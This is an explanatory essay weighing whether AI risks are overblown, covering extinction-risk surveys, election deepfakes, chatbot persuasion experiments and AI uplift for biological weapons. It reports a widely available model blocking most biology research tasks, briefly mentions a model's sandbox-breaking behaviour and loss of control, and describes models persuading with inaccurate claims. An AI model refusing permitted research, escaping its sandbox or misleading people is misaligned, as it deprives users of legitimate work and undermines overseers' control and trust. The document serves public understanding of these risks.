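# Are the Risks of Advanced AI Overblown or Underestimated? International Competition and the Stakes for the Long-Term Future

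## What it means for an AI risk to be overblown or underestimated

The risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that increasingly capable computer systems could do, because people misuse them or because the systems themselves go wrong. These harms range from faked videos and fraud, through cyberattacks and engineered viruses, to human extinction. People who study the subject disagree about how likely most of them are, how bad they would be and how much to spend on preventing them. Some think talk of extinction is guesswork that distracts from harm already happening. Others think AI companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control, and that governments have barely begun to respond.

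Much of the worry is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list it as one of three dangers in a contest between the United States and China. The other two are being overtaken by the rival and stumbling into war. The Trump administration says it is determined to win that contest. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain), and analysts disagree about how far behind it is. In the strict sense, a race is a competition in which each side gives up some safety to arrive first, so two countries that both build AI quickly are not necessarily in one. A race is hard to leave because of an externality,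 a cost or benefit of one actor's choice that falls on others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a loss of control would threaten the developer and its rival alike. A state that cuts corners on safety therefore bears only part of the danger it creates.

### Probability, severity, timing and money

A risk is overblown when people assign it more probability, harm or money than the evidence supports, and underestimated when they assign it less. The simplest error is about probability, as when someone thinks an event has a one-in-ten chance but the evidence points to one in a thousand. Errors about severity are easier to miss, because the same word covers very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. If business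 continues as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a panel survey from May and June 2026, defines a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, within five years. A very expensive software failure could meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

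Deadlines can also change when a forecast is repeated. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, backed him and put the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has "by 2030", although both also give the original wording elsewhere. These versions shorten the deadline by several years but keep the 10%. Other researchers attach different conditions to their estimates, so the percentages alone don't show who is more pessimistic. According to *Will AI kill us all---or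 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

A risk can also be neglected, meaning that it gets less attention or money than its expected harm and the chance of reducing it warrant. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers signed in 2023, makes a claim of this kind when it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so a person could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 30%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Matheny's argument, a standard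 reason to expect neglect, that extinction risks are market failures because a person who pays to reduce one gets no perceptible benefit. A risk can be overblown and neglected at once. For example, the public may think extinction far more likely than the evidence supports while governments spend less on preventing it than even a small chance would justify.

### Expected value

Expected value joins probability to severity: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose that a wave of AI-assisted fraud has a 90% chance of costing $10 billion next year, and that some AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of costing $100 trillion. (The figures are imaginary.)

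- Fraud: 0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion
- Catastrophe: 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

The catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, but its expected loss is still eleven times that of the fraud. Which one is better to spend money on preventing depends on how much the spending would reduce each loss. If $1 billion would halve the fraud, the expected benefit is $4.5 billion. If the same amount would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, the expected benefit is $10 billion. If it would cut that chance by only a hundredth, the benefit is $1 billion, and the money is better spent on reducing fraud.

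The 0.1% is the weak point of this calculation, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count, whereas banks can count fraud cases and correct the 90% as they go. The expected loss from an AI catastrophe changes in proportion to that guess, and below 0.009%, or about one in 11,000, fraud becomes the larger expected loss. The ranking in this example is therefore the same at 10%, 5% or 0.1%, but reverses at 0.001%. The $100 trillion is no more certain, because the loss from extinction depends heavily on whether one counts people not yet born. A complete calculation would also include the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress.

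Shendruk objects that the 10% figure has no data behind it and lends authority to a wild claim. She is right about the data. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, says in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", though he calls 10% within a decade not unreasonable. But missing data give no more support to a figure near zero than to 10%. The lack of data is a reason to distrust precise estimates and to ask whether a decision would still hold if the estimate were much lower.

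### What experts estimate

The most familiar numbers come from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading venues. On the basic question, their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

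The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of specialists in each risk with those of superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record on questions that resolve within a few years. The two groups differed widely on AI. The institute's 2026 panel considered the question separately for different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

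| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
| AI authors, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
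| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

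The last two rows suggest that people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The same panel's estimate was five times as high when it imagined faster progress, so two people who agree about what a powerful AI would do can still give very different odds if they disagree about when it will arrive.

Superforecasters are known for forecasting well, but those in the tournament did poorly on AI progress. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* describes a September 2025 follow-up on the capability levels that AI models had by then reached on four benchmarks. Superforecasters had given those levels a 9.7% chance on average, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. These results don't test anyone's extinction forecast, but they weaken the argument that the superforecasters' general track record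 is a reason to defer to their lower estimate.

A median also hides how little the experts agree. If five researchers say 1% and five say 19%, the median is 10%, an answer none of them gave. In the December 2024 survey, the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%. Hanania cites these figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who treats every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected value, which gives nearly double the result of using the median. Individual researchers are uncertain too. Of those who in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

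Agreement among estimates can also be weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's basic question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' estimates vary much more. Language models learn from text that includes years of such estimates, so they probably agree because they are repeating those figures.

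The wording of a question can change people's estimates of AI risk, sometimes enough to make them inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen through loss of control of AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question. Adding a hundred-year deadline to the broader question did not change the median. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures. Estimates that far apart could fall on either side of the break-even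 point in the fraud example.

Survey results also depend on who responds. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share who see at least a 10% risk would be about 20% instead of 40%. He called that a significant revision, though 20% of a field is still a lot of people. Self-selection was more extreme in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), where people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. Selection can also make a sample less worried than the field. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than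 they used to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts are also the least concerned. This might mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or only that worried people are more likely to study them.

Roughly half the respondents in the 2024 survey gave a figure of at least 10%, so it is hard to dismiss the worry as a fringe view, though that figure is an estimate, not a measurement.

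### What the public fears, and whether extinction talk distracts

Americans sound more alarmed than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue.

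These answers seem inconsistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which respondents gave numerical probabilities. The general public gave a 35% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity should also think it will probably kill at least 50 people. The samples and deadlines differ, so the contrast proves little by itself, but people who answer "somewhat likely" on a poll may be expressing unease more than a probability above one half. If the answers are taken at face value, the public considers the destruction of humanity more likely than experts do, but a smaller disaster less likely.

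Researchers can give extinction a sizeable probability and still worry more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the critics' argument that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms such as discrimination, lost privacy and weakened labour rights, and from research and regulation that would address them.

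Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of that charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then measured their concerns. The catastrophic headlines raised worry about catastrophe but did not lower worry about immediate harms, which participants rated as the greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against distraction in individual opinion. The experiments did not test for distraction in legislatures or fixed research budgets, where time or money devoted to one risk is unavailable for another.

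## Election deepfakes and AI persuasion

Most researchers in the 2024 survey worried about AI spreading false information, and many people who share this worry are thinking of the damage to elections. This fear is easier to check than the fear of extinction, because more than a hundred national elections took place in 2023 and 2024, when tools for faking images, voices and videos were already cheap. People fear both deepfakes, which are images or recordings that AI fabricates or alters to show something that never happened, and persuasion, in which a chatbot argues with a voter and changes their mind. So far the evidence on deepfakes is much more reassuring than that on persuasion.

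### The predictions for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was making it worse. That year's US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told regulators they had little time left to protect the July general election.

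The institute's own study was less alarming than that warning. It found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held or due since January 2023. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* notes that the researchers cautioned against fears of a direct effect on results. They also worried about public trust, which can suffer even if no result changes.

Similar alarms had arisen and faded before. OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019 partly because people might use them to generate misinformation, and Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 raised the same worry. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024), trace such fears back to photo retouching, which a failed 1912 US bill sought to restrict.

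### Counting the fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They checked their forecast against all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of known AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. In 39 cases, they judged that the person who made the content did not mean to deceive anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

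For the other 39 cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also point to "cheap fakes", misleading media made by ordinary editing or staging. In one Indian example, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

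A database of known cases can't include deepfakes that fooled everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many entries may be missing, though a separate list that the German Marshall Fund began in September 2023 had only 133. Neither list records how many people saw each fake or what they did afterwards.

Turing Institute researchers followed the UK, French and European Parliament elections through June and July 2024 and confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They later found far more in the US presidential election, including bot farms that imitated American voters, but the volume was still "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. They found no measurable effect on the result of any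 of these elections. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a small one, because nobody can rerun an election without the deepfakes, and a shift of a few tenths of a point would not show up in the totals.

In the most famous election deepfake of 2024, voters got a phone call before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Later in the campaign, two of the most prominent false stories, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI.

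### Why cheaper fakes did not change more minds

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the small effect by treating misinformation as a market. AI makes misinformation almost free to produce, but it was already cheap and plentiful. The limits are distribution and demand, since a new fake has to compete with everything else for attention, and people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe. Whether people believe a fake about a candidate therefore depends more on whom they support than on how polished the fake is. The Alan Turing Institute likewise says, in written evidence to Parliament, that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

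*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a partly different explanation. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception could damage their reputation or land them in court. If so, the restraint of 2024 depended partly on laws and norms, and could weaken if they do. Content that reaches only people who agree with it can still do harm. A researcher PolitiFact interviewed thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

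The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns now paid for the distribution that most deepfakes lack. Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he won his Senate race.

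Wins and losses are weak evidence of the ads' effect, though. Polls had already predicted a Democratic victory, and the margin without the ads is unknown. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had earlier won his primary after an ad supporting him showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, but whether that ad helped is also unknown. Many of the ads were also too absurd to deceive anyone. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell AI ads from real footage. That should matter less than it sounds if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that crude fakes already work on people who want to believe them.

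### Foreign influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda also struggle to get anyone to look at it. A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 briefly succeeded in October 2026. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a month-old account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate on X. A network of 15 apparent bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos. It had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. AI probably helped to make the videos, and the operation often uses it to swap the faces of real actors. But the views came from the large accounts, and researchers say the operation increasingly pays influencers. Darren Linvill, who tracks such campaigns at Clemson University, said "It is hard to persuade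 anybody of anything, ever", and thinks the campaigns can at most reinforce existing beliefs.

Most operations did worse. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. CNA reports that the expected surge in foreign activity around election day did not happen and that there was no sign that anyone altered vote counts. Some operations may come to light only later.

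OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts that it links to such campaigns, and has published several reports on them this year. In June it described accounts, likely from China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*). OpenAI has a commercial stake in that debate. In August it exposed a fake Russian-run think-tank that had reached relatively small audiences (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

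The most serious case came in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a second Russian front, the Social Research Center, which worked in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 out of six for impact, the first time it had given that rating, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded to the campaign publicly. An Iranian operation reached Category 4 by placing almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

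It is hard to say how much of this AI made possible. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the Russian centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The operators' own claims of influence are unreliable, because they even asked the chatbot to find incidents they could take credit for (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*). AI probably made the work cheaper, but the group still reached the public through human staff and editors.

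### When the AI argues back

All of these are one-way messages. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections, and experiments with chatbots give much more reason for concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots), and rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular side, and the conversations covered 707 issues.

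The average persuasive setup moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made the models less than one point more persuasive. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked better but made the models less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded,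 since telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more convincing. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

AI persuasion does not require a leading company's model either. The team trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, which raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

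In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still out-persuaded them and every other group in the study.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
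|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

After the debaters were coached against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This suggests its advantage comes from how much information it can supply. Participants were also bad at telling which claims were false.

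In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a UK fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

### From a paid experiment to an election

These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but several things could keep them from changing election results. The participants were paid, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters seek out anything similar. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and research finding that most political questions to chatbots are factual. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side,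 at least where no ruling group controls the information.

The effects fade too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation follow-up, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

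The effect on average opinion depends on how many people have these conversations. As a rough estimate, if the 8% had all had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiment, and all in the same direction, average opinion would move by about 1 point at first (0.08 × 12.9) and by 0.15 points months later (0.08 × 1.9). If half the public had such conversations, even the faded effect would be nearly 1 point. Points on an opinion scale don't translate directly into votes, but a shift of that size could matter in a close race.

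Voters' exposure to AI persuasion could well grow, because they don't have to start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The fear that cheap deepfakes would deceive enough voters to swing the elections of 2024 was overblown. The slower damage to trust is harder to dismiss, because deepfakes also let politicians claim that real recordings are fake, and election results don't measure that effect. It is also still unclear whether conversations with AI can swing an election, and counting deepfakes won't settle that question. A better test would be to randomly assign some voters in a real campaign to talk with an AI, then compare how the groups vote.

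## AI help with biological weapons

One fear about AI is that a chatbot could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The evidence on this conflicts. AI models now outscore most virologists on questions about laboratory work, but in a large randomised trial in a real laboratory, novices who had such models were no more likely to complete the work than novices who had only the internet.

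Both results relate to uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they had before. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift also depends on who is asking, because an expert can spot a wrong answer that would waste a week of a beginner's time.

### Plans, exam questions and laboratory work

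The easiest way to test whether AI would help someone carry out a biological attack is to study attack plans on paper. In 2024 the research organisation RAND concluded from a planning study that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. Those models are long out of date, and the quality of a plan is weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed, because a good plan can fail in practice and a poor one can improve as people work on it.

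The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, is closer to practical lab work. Its questions describe experiments that have gone wrong, and test-takers must say how to fix them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored 55% to 61%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. These scores are remarkable, but they measure knowledge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

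The person who writes a troubleshooting question has already done part of the work by noticing what matters and describing it in the right terms, and a novice may do neither. Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone.

That 28% comes from a study of computer-based biology tasks by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. AI can do more when it works through such tasks itself. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out many steps on their own, matched or beat human experts on tasks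 that combine biology and programming. But making a virus also requires handling cells and equipment, and these scores don't measure whether AI helps with that.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus. Participants got no instructions beyond the goal of each task and basic safety training.

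The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result is no reason to think that AI made people worse at the tasks.

Other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's confidence in their chatbots fell over the weeks.

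The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected these forecasts from 77 people before the results were known:

| Median forecast of | Complete core tasks, internet only | Complete core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
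| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What so wide an interval allows

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison provides very little information. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. It suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

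At the bottom of the range, AI reduces the success rate by about a quarter. At the top, it makes success more than two and a half times as likely. The trial therefore proved neither uplift nor its absence. A multiple of 1, which means no effect, is well inside the range, but the same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. The interval does make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these novices using these models.

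The estimate for completing all three core tasks is similar, a multiple of 1.32 with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 such novices would succeed with the internet alone, the number with AI could be anywhere from about 46 to 155. Where the true number falls in that range matters for deciding how strictly to guard a model, but the trial was too small to determine it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

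Before seeing the trial's results, the forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards they gave 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill roughly doubled their first estimate. One reason it did not rise fivefold may be that the question included accidental leaks, which have little to do with novices. Another is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

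### Whether the hands or the advice failed

Many people took the trial as proof of the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, tested that interpretation on one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested clumsy laboratory work. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

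The 41% is a generous figure, since people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. Even so, many participants failed before their manual skill was tested, and in the recorded conversations the models often gave them wrong advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but by November 2026 nobody seemed to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

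### How the developers classify their own models

AI companies have acted without waiting for another trial. Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent as High. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a similar danger, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

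Anthropic now uses two levels:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. As *CB Threat Models* summarises it, a model at this level could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model reaches it if it could take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

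Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and has since done the same with Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*). Treating a model as CB-1 means giving it the safeguards that level requires, which a company can reasonably do without proof that the model has reached it. The classifications therefore conflict with the trial less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues measured what ordinary novices achieved with mid-2025 models, while the companies are asking what the worst user might achieve with newer ones.

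The boundary of CB-2 is harder to defend. The earlier wording referred to a model helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help such a team without replacing the world's best specialists. This matters in practice because in June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still judged it to be below CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the same decision about Mythos 5.1, noted how heavily it depends on evaluations that people have to run by hand, and few outsiders can repeat those.

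These precautions hinder legitimate science. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's widely available model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Organisations that want the less restricted version have to apply for it.

### Skill, materials and intent

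Sceptics think information was never the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. An attacker also needs materials, a working weapon, a way to release it and the will to kill large numbers of people. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants didn't have to combine their separate tasks into one project, yet about 94% failed to complete the core tasks.

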